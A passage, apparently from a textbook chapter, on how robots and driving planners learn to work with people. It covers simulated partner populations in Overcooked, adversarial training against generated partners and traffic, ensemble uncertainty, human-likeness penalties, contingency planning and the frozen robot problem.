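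The player's learning also makes it hard to tell whether the robot has improved. If rallies get longer, the player may just have got used to the robot. Engineers who test each version as they finish it can't separate this effect from improvements in the robot. Abeyruwan and colleagues reduced this problem by testing all versions at the end, in random order, without telling the player which was which.

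A robot in public will always meet newcomers as well as regulars, so it is better to keep the data from early encounters and, where privacy rules allow, give the human model a rough count of each person's previous encounters with the robot. Where the robot can't recognise people, as on most roads, engineers can at least track how people respond to one standard manoeuvre from month to month and collect new data when the response changes.

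## Training the robot against varied simulated people

No set of recordings covers everyone a robot will meet, so engineers can train the robot with many different simulated people instead of looking for one accurate human model. An error in any one simulated person then matters less.

The product is usually a policy, not a planner that searches again at every step. Let $V(\pi, \mu_z)$ be the expected return when a robot with policy $\pi$ meets a person who behaves according to $\mu_z$, where $z$ stands for that person's habits, skill and preferences. Training with a varied population looks for

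$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[V(\pi, \mu_z)\big],$$

where $D$ determines how often each kind of person appears in training. Adversarial training replaces the random draw with a search for people the robot handles badly.

### A cloned partner compared with no human data

Much of the evidence comes from the cooking game Overcooked. Carroll, Shah and colleagues used it in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) to test *self-play*, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play had produced agents that beat human experts at Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help the agent, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In one example from the paper, an agent picks an option worth 8 if its partner makes the best move, but the partner errs and both get 1.

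Carroll and colleagues recorded 12 to 17 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained a behaviour-cloned player on each half. One clone served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human at test time. Agents trained by self-play, or in a small population of three agents, scored very well with partners trained the same way and much worse with the test clone. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the first clone did far better with the test clone than those agents did.

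Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best alternative in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people adapt and the test clone cannot. For example, the self-play agents always used one route to deliver soup in the smallest kitchen, and people learned to keep out of the way. Carroll and colleagues left out games in which participants mostly watched or obstructed the agent. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

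Training with a clone has its own form of model exploitation. In most kitchens, agents that trained with a competent clone from the start learned to let it do the cooking. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the clone.

The experiments also included planners in two of the kitchens. A planner that modeled its partner as an optimal player did poorly with the test clone, partly because people move more slowly than that model predicted. A planner that used the test clone itself as its human model did much better. But with the first clone as its model, built from the same kind of recordings, the planner often got stuck and earned little or no reward.

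The planner failed because the clones in this experiment were deterministic, which kept the search manageable. Suppose the planner predicts that its partner will step aside, but the partner doesn't. If both then return to where they were, the planner makes the same wrong prediction again, and the loop can last for the rest of the game. A little randomness would break many such loops, so the experiment probably overstates how fragile planners are. Even so, the agent trained by reinforcement learning faced the same mismatch between the two clones and still played well.

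Carroll and colleagues considered whether their main result might be due to the cl  one's randomness rather than its resemblance to people. Clones act more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one exposes an agent to more situations. They thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population training should then also have produced robust agents, but it didn't. However, they used a population of only three, which is a weak test. They also suggested training with many human models, which "need not even be accurate" if together they cover the range of human behaviour.

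### Preferences that clones and score-seekers miss

One clone covers little of that range. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) compared the Overcooked clones' games with games played by people and found that the clones' games occupied only a narrow part of the space.

By then, researchers were training agents with populations of dozens of self-play partners. These partners differ in skill and habits, but all are trained to maximize the score. Yu and colleagues built a simulated kitchen where cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup, and the tomatoes are farther away. Every partner in one such population made onion soup. An agent trained with them added onions to pots where a person had started a tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

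Their method gives simulated people preferences of their own:

1. List events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and draw a random weight for each. The weighted sum is a simulated person's private reward.
2. Train pairs of players in which the simulated person maximises the private reward and the partner maximises the game score.
3. Remove simulated people whose event counts are close to someone else's.
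4. Mix the rest with an equal number of score-seeking partners, and train the final agent with random draws from this pool of 36.

Yu and colleagues prove that every fixed way of playing can result from some private reward. The proof doesn't cover people who adapt, and in practice the method can produce only preferences about events that the designers listed.

When paired with models trained to imitate people, the new agent scored about the same as older agents in two of three kitchens and slightly better in the third. When paired with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes into pots, it scored 278 in the two-soup kitchen, while the older agents scored between 16 and 23. Engineers who tested only with the imitation models would have missed this difference.

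Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers, about a dozen per kitchen. When the volunteers explored freely, they preferred the new agent. When they played for points, it did about as well as the other agents in the two simplest kitchens. In another kitchen with several kinds of soup, it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others.

### Generating new partners

A pool of 36 partners is still finite. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced GAMMA, a method that replaces the pool with a model that can generate as many partners as training requires.

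1. Collect games from an existing population of simulated players, from people, or from both. The simulated datasets had 100,000 games each.
2. Train an *encoder* $q$ that reads a recorded game $\tau$ and summarises a player's style in a vector $z$ of 16 numbers.
3. At the same time, train a *decoder* $p$ that predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far.
4. For each training game, draw a new $z$ at random, let the decoder play as that partner, and train the agent by reinforcement learning to cooperate with it.

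The encoder and decoder together maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the player's actions $a_t$. The second keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution usually decodes into a competent player. Draws that fall between the styles in the data produce new partners.

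When a few human games are available, GAMMA can concentrate on human-like partners. Liang and colleagues run the human games through the encoder, average the resulting vectors, and sample new partners near that average. They also retrain the decoder on the human games.

In one study, 80 people each played one-minute games with different types of agents in random order. The table gives average scores in two difficult kitchens, one with a single kind of soup and one with two.

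| Source of the training partners | One soup: used directly | One soup: through GAMMA | Two soups: used directly | Two soups: through GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agents at several skill levels | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| Agents with mutually incompatible habits | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Agents rewarded for varied behaviour | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
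| Varied agents plus human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

Generated partners did better in seven of the eight direct comparisons. The rise from 76.2 to 81.1 and the fall from 85.3 to 77.5 were not statistically significant. In the two-soup kitchen, having some human data helped a great deal. The full method had no clear advantage there over training with an ordinary clone of a few dozen human games, because the difference between 93.1 and 85.3 was not significant either.

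The generator can only recombine behavior that is in its data. The agents with incompatible habits never used tomatoes, so the partners generated from their games didn't either, and the final agent did badly in the two-soup kitchen.

Small human datasets are also easy to overfit. In an earlier round of the study, Liang and colleagues compared retraining the whole generator on the human games with retraining only the decoder. Retraining the whole generator scored higher in the one-soup kitchen (91.8 against 82.8) but far lower in the two-soup kitchen (34.1 against 103.8), where they had fewer human games. They later found that stronger regularisation largely fixed this.

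### Searching for partners the agent handles badly

Random draws spend much of the training on partners the agent already plays well with. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, search for difficult partners instead. Their method, GOAT, starts from a trained GAMMA generator and freezes it. A second network, the adversary, then learns which vectors $z$ to feed into the decoder. Each partner it finds plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the agent. The adversary learns to increase the difference,

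$$\text{regret} = V(\mu_z, \mu_z) - V(\pi, \mu_z),$$

while the agent learns to reduce it.

Regret is a partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. Choosing partners with high regret keeps the adversary from picking ones that are useless. Suppose one partner stands still. It scores 0 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent, which does all the work, so the regret is −40. A second partner passes onions across the counter. It scores 100 with a copy of itself and 60 with the agent, which ignores the onions, so the regret is 40. An adversary that maximises regret would pick the second partner, whereas one that minimised the agent's score would pick the first, from which the agent has little to learn.

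Chaudhary and colleagues trained an adversary to minimise the score. It concentrated on one small region of the generator, where it found partners such as one that stood in a corner. The agent trained against this adversary did worse with a behaviour-cloned model of a human than the agent trained on regret.

However, a partner's score with a copy of itself can understate what it could achieve with a good helper. A partner who fills pots but never delivers a soup scores 0 with its copy, but a good helper could deliver every soup it cooks. The regret for this partner can never be positive, so the adversary is not rewarded for presenting it, even if the agent fails with it. Some of the scripted partners in Yu and colleagues' tests behaved this way.

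Forty people played with GOAT and five other agents in the same two kitchens. In the two-soup kitchen, GOAT scored 38% higher than the previous best agent in the comparison. In the other kitchen, its score was not significantly different from GAMMA's. The comparison left out the version of GAMMA that uses human games, which had the highest scores in Liang and colleagues' study. It therefore doesn't show whether searching for hard partners is better than collecting a few dozen human games.

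### A forecaster that plays against the planner

The same idea applies to training the forecasts that a planner relies on. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Joint Forecasting and Planning* (Kedia, Dan and Choudhury, 2023) begins with the example of a car overtaking a cyclist. Cyclists seldom swerve, so a forecaster that learns the most likely motion predicts that the cyclist will ride straight on, and the planner passes close by. Human drivers leave room anyway. The training method is designed to extract information from their behaviour about which rare events are worth guarding against.

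Let $c(\xi_R, \xi_H)$ be the cost, mainly the risk of collision, when the robot follows path $\xi_R$ and the people follow $\xi_H$. Hats mark the planned and forecast paths, and paths without hats come from the recordings. The forecaster, with parameters $\theta$, and the planner, with parameters $\psi$, play the game

$$\max_\theta \min_\psi \; \mathbb{E}\big[c(\hat\xi_R, \hat\xi_H) - c(\xi_R, \hat\xi_H)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \,\|\, P)\big] \le \delta.$$

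The forecaster gains when its forecast makes the planner's path dangerous but leaves the human demonstrator's path safe. A small swerve by the cyclist meets this condition because the demonstrator left room for it. If the forecast shows the cyclist veering across the whole road, both paths are dangerous and the forecaster gains little. The constraint keeps the forecast distribution $P_\theta$ within a distance $\delta$ of the real distribution $P$.

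Training starts with a forecaster and a planner fitted to the recordings in the usual way. In each round, the forecaster produces forecasts, the planner produces paths, and each network is updated slightly to improve its objective in the game.

Kedia and colleagues tested the method in a simulator with five pedestrians and on recordings of real pedestrians. In both, the new planner's paths had lower collision costs than an ordinary planner's when checked against how the people actually moved. The forecaster's average position error nevertheless rose by about 2% in the simulator and 5% on the recordings, so forecasts can be more useful to a planner while scoring worse in an open-loop test. Nobody in either test reacted to the robot, so the results concern rare human motion and do not show whether the planner copes with people's responses to its behaviour.

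### Traffic models as adversaries

In traffic, other cars react, and more than one can cause trouble at once. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) turn a learned traffic model into an opponent for a robot car's planner.

1. Every surrounding car gets a label, "ordinary" or "attacker". One network drives both kinds, using the same vocabulary of short motions.
2. The method runs the scene with ordinary cars only, then selects the car best placed to obstruct the robot car. It adds a second attacker only if it predicts that the pair will do more damage than one car alone.
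3. To work out each attacker's contribution, it reruns the scene with that car switched back to ordinary. If the robot car scores 0.6 against both attackers, 0.9 when the first drives normally and 0.65 when the second does, the first attacker contributed 0.3 and the second 0.05. The training reward combines this figure with the effect of switching both back at once.
4. The adversary is then frozen while the planner trains against it and in ordinary traffic.

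Training both sides at the same time used 2.35 times as much computing, and one of three runs failed.

Training compares the planner's score in each attack with the original planner's score in the same attack, and gives extra weight to the attacks where the planner does worst by comparison. On a set of hard scenarios, the original planner scored 77.5 and the fully trained one scored 80.1. A version trained on the average across attacks, without the extra weight, scored 76.8, so practice against adversaries helped only when the worst attacks counted more.

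Adversarial training improved the learned planner more on a benchmark of rare, difficult interactions, raising its score from 34.9 to 40.7. PDM-Closed, an older planner built from hand-written rules, still did better, with a score of 45.9.

### Realistic drivers and useful drivers

All these methods are meant to keep simulated people close to real ones, on the assumption that realism makes them better training partners. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption with eight models of drivers and six models of people handing over an object.

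The driver models controlled the traffic on a simulated three-lane motorway. Three of them, Gipps, Krauß and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), were standard hand-built models with parameters fitted to recordings of German motorways. They set a car's speed based on the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed, and all three used the same rule for changing lanes. Three more were neural networks trained to clone the recorded drivers' behaviour. The last two accelerated and steered at random.

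| Driver model | Type | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps | Hand-built | 0% |
| Krauß | Hand-built | 0% |
| IDM | Hand-built | 0.06% |
| Attention network | Cloned | 44.6% |
| Mixture density network | Cloned | 49.4% |
| Simple network | Cloned | 63.1% |
| Random | Random | 90.8% |
| Random, with wider steering | Random | 98.2% |

Real motorway drivers hardly ever crash, so the cloned models are plainly poor imitations. Compounding error is the likely cause.

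Jiang and colleagues trained one robot policy with each model, repeating the training three times. They then tested every policy with all eight models, refitted to a separate set of recordings. A model's training value is the average reward its policy earned across the eight tests.

The handover experiment followed the same plan. It used six models of the giver, all from recordings of pairs of people passing a baton. Three ignored the receiver's hand and three reacted to it. The robot had to bring its hand within 20 cm of the giver's. Both hands were points moving freely in space, which leaves out most of what makes a real handover difficult.

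Jiang and colleagues judged each measure of realism by how good a policy engineers would get if they trained with the model it rates highest. A regret of 0 means that model was the best training partner, and 1 means it was the worst. No measure was reliable for both handovers and driving. One common measure, the Fréchet distance, compares the overall distributions of generated and recorded movements. For handovers, it rated the worst of the six models highest in all 14 configurations. For driving, its regret ranged from 0 to 0.85, depending on how the movements were compressed before the comparison. A simpler measure, which compares features such as speed and acceleration one at a time and averages the differences, gave its highest ratings to the best driver model and the worst giver model.

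The best driver model by that simpler measure was the cloned network with the 63% crash rate. More generally, policies trained with cloned drivers performed fairly well with hand-built ones, while policies trained with hand-built drivers performed badly with cloned ones. Training with the random drivers produced poor policies, even though those drivers were the most dangerous. Jiang and colleagues suggest that difficult behaviour helps only when it has enough structure for the robot to learn from. The pattern was weaker for handovers, where the person and the robot share a goal.

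Part of the clones' advantage may come from how the paper measures training value. Five of the eight test models are clones or random drivers, so a policy's average depends heavily on how well it copes with drivers that nobody will meet. The results with only IDM drivers in the test traffic avoid this problem. In that test, the policy trained with IDM earned an average reward of 26.9, and the policies trained with Gipps, Krauß and all three cloned models earned more, so training with the same type of driver as in the test was not the best preparation. IDM traffic is orderly, and a policy that trains in it may encounter too few close calls to learn how to avoid them. However, every policy had the same 40,000 training steps, so the IDM policy may just have learned more slowly.

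These tests show that engineers can't choose a training partner by realism scores alone. Because they all took place in simulation, they don't show that training with crash-prone clones prepares a robot for real drivers. A policy can benefit from practising with drivers who crash half the time, but the tests don't support using such clones as the human model inside a planner, which would make bad decisions if it predicted such crashes on an ordinary motorway.

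### What keeps an adversary believable

An adversary with no limits would make every simulated driver ram the robot car, and the robot would learn nothing about traffic. Choosing simulated drivers by regret, the gap between how well the robot did and how well it could have done, excludes drivers with whom nobody could do well, but it doesn't exclude implausible ones. For example, the robot could learn from a driver who speeds up whenever it signals and brakes whenever it stops signalling, but perhaps no real driver behaves this way.

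GOAT relies on its frozen generator to exclude implausible partners. The generator learned from competent simulated cooks, but it could still produce a partner who stood in a corner. It learned from no human games, so its partners are believable only in that they resemble other software agents.

Kedia and colleagues' limit on the distance from the data looks stricter, but their training procedure replaces it with a penalty that behaves differently. Suppose cyclists swerve 1% of the time and the adversarial forecaster predicts 20%. The distance in the constraint, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta \| P)$, is

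$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.01} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.99} \approx 0.43.$$

If cyclists never swerve, the first term becomes infinite, so the constraint rules out the forecast. Training, however, penalizes the forecaster for giving low probability to what the recorded people did. Apart from a constant, this penalty is the distance in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| P_\theta)$. That distance is about 0.18 when cyclists swerve 1% of the time and 0.22 when they never do. The trained forecaster can therefore give probability to events that never happen, if the gain outweighs this modest penalty.

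Nie and colleagues limited the number of attackers to two and checked how far the attackers' motion departed from ordinary driving. When they searched harder for damaging attacks, the attacks became stronger and less realistic, and the surrounding cars collided with one another more often. With the limits in place, the attacks were fairly mild, lowering the average score of seven planners from 70.2 to 67.5.

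All these limits measure similarity to existing data. An attacker can still respond to a sharp merge with ordinary motions but in a way no human driver would. Checking for such reactions requires the kind of encounters described in the previous section.

### What robustness costs

Practice with difficult people can make a robot too cautious around everyone else. Nie and colleagues' planner shows some of this effect in simulated traffic without attackers. On the hard scenarios, its overall score was higher than the original planner's and its collision score improved from 89.2 to 93.4, but its progress score fell from 87.9 to 83.6 and its comfort score from 99.3 to 95.2.

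Part of the training keeps the planner close to its original behaviour in ordinary traffic. When Nie and colleagues removed that part, the score on a random sample of scenarios fell from 90.7 to 88.6, below the original planner's 90.0, while the score on the hard scenarios hardly changed (from 80.1 to 80.2).

Training can easily make a robot too cautious, as the merge with the payoffs used earlier shows. If 5% of real drivers refuse to yield, merging is worth 4.5 on average and waiting is worth 2. An adversary that raises the share of refusals to 10% in training lowers the value of merging to 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. The robot therefore learns to wait, and among real drivers it gets 2.5 less per encounter, on average, than it would by merging.

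This loss occurs because the robot treats all drivers alike. Suppose the drivers who refuse to yield also speed up when the robot signals. A policy that takes recent history as input can then wait for those drivers and merge in front of the rest, which is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6 on average. That policy is the best one whether refusals make up 5% of the training encounters or 50%. The agents in the GAMMA study had this kind of memory, and one participant noticed that an agent began leaving onions on the counter after the participant did. If people give no such clue before the robot has to commit, the share of difficult people in training has to stay close to the real share.

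## Choosing plans when the model may be wrong

A planner with trained models of people still needs a rule for choosing between plans when the models' predictions differ. Suppose the robot car is about to merge and has four models of the driver in the next lane. Three predict that the driver will yield, and the fourth predicts that the driver won't. The robot can merge now, edge forward and decide later, or wait. The table gives the reward each model predicts for each plan.

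| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge now | 10 | 10 | 10 | −20 | 2.5 | −20 |
| Edge forward, decide later | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5.25 | 0 |
| Wait | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A planner that relies only on the first model merges, one that maximises the average outcome across the models edges forward, and one that maximises the worst-case outcome waits. Engineers can therefore change the robot's behaviour a great deal by changing how it plans, without retraining the models.

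The plain average treats the four models as equally likely. If $p$ is the probability that the fourth is right, merging is worth $10 - 30p$, edging forward $7 - 7p$ and waiting 3. Merging is best when $p$ is below 13%, waiting is best when it is above 57%, and edging forward is best in between, so a rough estimate of $p$ is often enough. Planning for the worst case ignores $p$, so one absurdly pessimistic model can determine every choice. A compromise is to average each action's value over only the worst half of the models. That gives −5 for merging, 3.5 for edging forward and 3 for waiting, so the robot edges forward.

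### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a set of networks that engineers train for the same task from different random starting weights, and often on different random samples of the recordings. Where data are plentiful, the networks end up making similar predictions. Where data are thin, each extrapolates in its own way, so disagreement is a sign that a plan has left the data. The planner can subtract it from a plan's score:

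$$\text{score}(u_R) = \operatorname{mean}_k R_k(u_R) - \kappa\,\operatorname{sd}_k R_k(u_R), \qquad R_k(u_R) = R_R\big(u_R, f_k(s, u_R)\big).$$

Here $f_k$ is the $k$-th human model, sd is the standard deviation across models, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. In the merge example, the standard deviations are 13 for merging, 3 for edging forward and 0 for waiting. With $\kappa = 0.5$ the robot edges forward, and with $\kappa = 1$ it waits.

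This penalty counteracts the selection effect. In the earlier example with 100 equally good plans, the model overestimated the best-looking unfamiliar plan by about 6.7 on average and the best-looking familiar one by about 2.2. If the ensemble's disagreement matched the size of the errors, setting $\kappa$ to about 2.25 would cancel both overestimates, and the planner would no longer favour unfamiliar plans.

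In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), Filos, Tigas and colleagues tested ensembles on a simulated car. Each network in an ensemble estimates how likely an expert driver is to follow a given path, and the planner looks for a path that reaches the goal and that the networks rate as likely. They trained the networks in one simulated town, then tested the car on kinds of road that town didn't have. The table shows how often the car reached its destination without an infraction.

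| How the planner combines the networks | Unusual turns (70 runs) | Hills (40 runs) | Roundabouts (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses one network | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Takes the highest rating | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Takes the average rating | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Takes the lowest rating | 87% | 88% | 42% |

Both cautious rules, the average and the worst case, did better than a single network everywhere, while using the most optimistic network did very badly at roundabouts. The results don't show which cautious rule is better, since the two differ by only two to four runs in each column. They are close partly because the planner averages logarithms of probabilities. If three networks give a path a probability of 0.5 and the fourth gives it 0.0001, the ordinary average is 0.375, but averaging the logarithms gives the equivalent of 0.06. A very low probability from one network therefore lowers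 a path's score sharply under either rule.

Even the best rule failed at most roundabouts, and Filos and colleagues concede that accounting for uncertainty is not always enough for the robot to recover. The networks also scored only the robot's own path and did not account for how other people would respond to it.

The networks in an ensemble can also all make the same error, because they share training data and usually have the same design and inputs. Every network trained on the misleading traffic log described earlier would predict that about 82% of drivers yield, when only about 50% would yield to the robot, so there would be no disagreement to penalise. If all four models in the merge example predicted yielding, the worst case for merging would be 10, and even the most cautious rule would choose to merge.

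Engineers can reduce this risk by combining models that are likely to fail in different ways, such as a black-box network and a theory-of-mind model, but this helps only if at least one of them is right about the manoeuvre in question. Under a worst-case rule, adding more models can also make the robot too cautious, because each plan's lowest score can fall but never rise.

### Penalties for plans unlike human behaviour

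A second kind of penalty needs no ensemble. The planner can estimate how likely a human driver would be to choose a plan, and mark down the unlikely ones:

$$u_R^* = \arg\max_{u_R}\; R_R\big(u_R, f(s, u_R)\big) + \alpha \log q(u_R \mid s).$$

The model $q$ gives the probability that a human in the robot's place would choose $u_R$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much resemblance to human driving counts relative to predicted reward. Suppose that 1% of human drivers would merge at once, 20% would edge forward and 79% would wait, and that the planner has only the first, over-optimistic model. The planner merges if $\alpha$ is below 1, edges forward if $\alpha$ is between 1 and 2.9, and waits if $\alpha$ is higher. The penalty can therefore prevent a bad merge even when the planner has not detected the model's error, but it would also prevent a safe merge that human drivers rarely make.

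The single-network planner in Filos and colleagues' comparison uses this idea. The planner comes from *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine, 2018). It scores each path by the log-probability that an expert would drive it plus the log-probability that it achieves the goal. Engineers can add new penalties after training, for example to avoid potholes that appeared in no recording. In simulation, Rhinehart and colleagues gave the car goals on the wrong side of the road, and it still drove towards them on the correct side because experts rarely drive on the wrong one.

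The same penalty can shape a policy during training. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, used it on simulated cars trained by self-play, to keep them from relying on habits that only their copies share. Cornelisse and Vinitsky first cloned a reference policy $\tau$ from 30 minutes of human driving, then trained the robot's policy $\pi$ to maximise

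$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(o_t, a_t) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid o_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid o_t)\big)\Big],$$

where $o_t$ is what the car observes, $a_t$ is its action, $r$ is the reward for reaching its goal, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary self-play. As $\lambda$ grows, the policy approaches the human clone, including the clone's mistakes.

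As in the training method of Kedia and colleagues, this penalty stays small when the policy occasionally takes actions that no human would take. It grows large only when the policy almost stops taking human actions.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes where the other cars replayed recorded human driving. The penalty cut the collision rate from 27.3% to 14.7%, while the share of cars that left the road rose from 7.0% to 9.3%. They attribute the increase to flaws the penalized policy copied from the clone. The replayed cars can't react to the robot, so some of the remaining collisions might not happen with real drivers.

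Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, scaled the method up to 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving. The penalty, again based on 30 minutes of human data, reduced the share of scenes in which the robot caused a collision from 2.1% to 0.7%. Off-road driving rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, so the share of scenes completed without failure stayed at about 97%. The cars also took an average of 6.4 seconds to complete a scene, up from 3.8, so some of the improvement may come from driving more slowly and leaving larger gaps.

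The benefit was less clear when the other cars could react. In the 200 scenes with the most crossing paths, the penalty lowered the rate of at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% when the other cars replayed recordings. When they reacted according to the Intelligent Driver Model, the rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. A policy whose clone had learned from three hours of human driving had a rate of 3.6%, close to the 3.8% without the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues note that neither kind of simulated traffic establishes how the policies would perform on a real road.

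Staying close to human behaviour has two more basic weaknesses. It can rule out useful new plans, such as the backing-up signal that Sadigh and colleagues' planner found. It also assumes that people respond to a robot as they would to a person. If drivers have learned that robot cars always give way, an ordinary merge may fail because the drivers don't yield. The penalty would not discourage this merge, because the plan is familiar and only the response is new.

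Alternatively, the planner can keep its plan close to the one it assumed when making its prediction, whether or not a human would drive that way. Distelzweig and colleagues base their planner on the idea that other drivers respond mainly to the intention a manoeuvre expresses, such as moving left, and much less to its exact path. If so, the planner can adjust the path a little without invalidating the prediction. This approach can't correct a prediction that was wrong to begin with.

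### Deciding later

Edging forward does well in the merge example because the robot can observe the driver before it commits. A planner that compares only fixed sequences of actions would miss this benefit. If the robot had to decide in advance what to do after edging forward, the scores might be 7, 7, 7 and −23 for completing the merge, and would all be 0 for dropping back. Both plans are worse on average than waiting. The robot can get 7, 7, 7 and 0 only if it plans to complete the merge or drop back depending on what it sees.

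*Contingency planning* makes this possible by giving a plan a shared first part and several later branches, one for each way the situation might develop. If model $k$ has probability $p_k$, the planner solves

$$\max_{u_{\text{shared}}} \sum_k p_k \max_{u_k} R_k\big(u_{\text{shared}}, u_k\big).$$

The order of the two maximisations matters because the robot chooses $u_{\text{shared}}$ before it knows which model is right, and the branch $u_k$ afterwards. *CoPlanner* (2025), a learned driving planner, divides the cost of a plan into the same two parts, one for the shared segment and one for the branch that follows.

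The formula assumes that the robot can tell the cases apart when the branches separate. Suppose it misreads a fraction $m$ of drivers, so that it sometimes drops back when the driver would have yielded and sometimes merges when the driver won't. The average value of edging forward becomes $(21 - 44m)/4$, which is higher than the value of waiting as long as the robot misreads fewer than about one driver in five.

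When the plan branches therefore matters, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to choose that moment. If the plan branches too early, the robot has to commit before the driver has shown what they will do. If it branches too late, the robot becomes cautious because the shared part of the plan must stay safe under conflicting futures for longer. If branching comes after the end of the planning horizon, the robot is back to a single sequence of actions that has to work for every future.

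Some planners branch once the predicted futures have moved a set distance apart. Others calculate the last moment at which every branch is still safe, or optimise the branching time along with the path. The distance rule takes little computation but depends on a hand-tuned threshold, and the last-safe-moment rule tends to be conservative because it is based on the worst case.

Many contingency planners treat the probabilities of the branches as fixed, although the robot's first actions may change them. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) includes this influence in the plan. In its model of an intersection, a human driver is either a leader, who expects to go first, or a follower, who yields. The driver keeps one role for the first part of the horizon, then may switch in response to how the robot has moved. With two possible roles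 in each part, the planner considers four branches, and it can find plans in which an assertive start makes the driver more likely to yield.

The planner of He and colleagues produced such behaviour in simulation. However, its rule for switching roles is hand-designed and assumes that people tend to take the role the robot leaves open. Relying on this rule strongly favours assertive plans, which would be dangerous if a driver responded to assertiveness by speeding up.

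Contingency plans protect only against the outcomes they include. A planner with branches for yielding and for holding speed has no branch for a driver who panics and stops. Adding outcomes quickly increases the computation required. Five nearby drivers who may each yield or not produce 32 combinations, or 1,024 if each can change their decision once. Zheng and colleagues report that specialised solvers can handle small trees of branches in tens of milliseconds, but that dense traffic usually forces the planner to discard branches, which may include the one that matters.

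### How far ahead to plan

Short horizons and frequent replanning limit compounding error, but a plan's score leaves out anything that happens after the horizon. Suppose edging forward lowers the robot's reward by 1 over the first two seconds because it loses progress, and the merge it makes possible adds 8 over the next four. A 1.5-second horizon includes only the loss. Replanning doesn't help, because the next plan also stops before the benefit begins, so the robot may keep waiting until the gap closes.

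A short horizon can also make a robot too aggressive. If cutting in saves the robot half a second and the driver behind responds four seconds later by closing the next gap, a two-second plan includes the time saved but not the response. Gradual effects on people's habits, such as drivers learning not to yield to the robot, are beyond any practical horizon.

Engineers can score a short plan partly on an estimate of how good its final situation is. If they learn that estimate from data, it can be wrong in unfamiliar situations, just as the model of people can. For safety, they can require every plan to end in a state from which the robot can always avoid a collision, such as a stop with enough room around it. Zheng and colleagues describe this requirement as a way to keep short plans safe beyond their horizon, provided that the assumptions about other road users hold. This requirement does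 not help the robot account for benefits that arrive after the plan ends.

### The frozen robot problem

Caution can leave a robot with no acceptable plan, which is called the frozen robot problem. For example, a pedestrian might be walking towards a robot down the middle of a corridor four metres wide. At 1.4 m/s, the pedestrian could reach either wall in under a second and a half. If the robot needs two seconds to reach the pedestrian and avoids any space the pedestrian might occupy by then, it can't pass on either side. Kedia and colleagues describe the equivalent on a road, where a robot car stays behind a cyclist indefinitely because the cyclist could swerve.

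The worst-case rule shows how this happens. Suppose the merge example had a fifth model, in which the driver hits the robot whatever it does and every plan scores −100. All three plans would then have the same worst case, so the rule couldn't choose between them, and a planner that requires a minimum level of safety would reject them all. Comparing each plan with the best plan under the same model avoids this problem. The fifth model then has no effect on the choice, because every plan scores the same under it. The most a plan could fall short of the best one is 23 for merging, 7 for waiting and 3 for edging forward, so the robot edges forward.

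Zheng and colleagues credit the name of the problem to a 2010 paper by Trautman and Krause. A robot that predicts where people in a dense crowd would go if they ignored it may find no free path, however accurate its predictions are. Pedestrians get through such crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman and Krause therefore argued that the robot should predict its own path and everyone else's together, so that it can find paths that open up as people adjust.

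This reply depends on people making room for robots. A planner that expects them to do so more than they will can cause collisions, as in Mustafa and colleagues' on-ramp tests. Contingency planning limits the risk. For example, the robot can move a little to one side of the corridor, see whether the pedestrian moves to the other, and stop if they don't.

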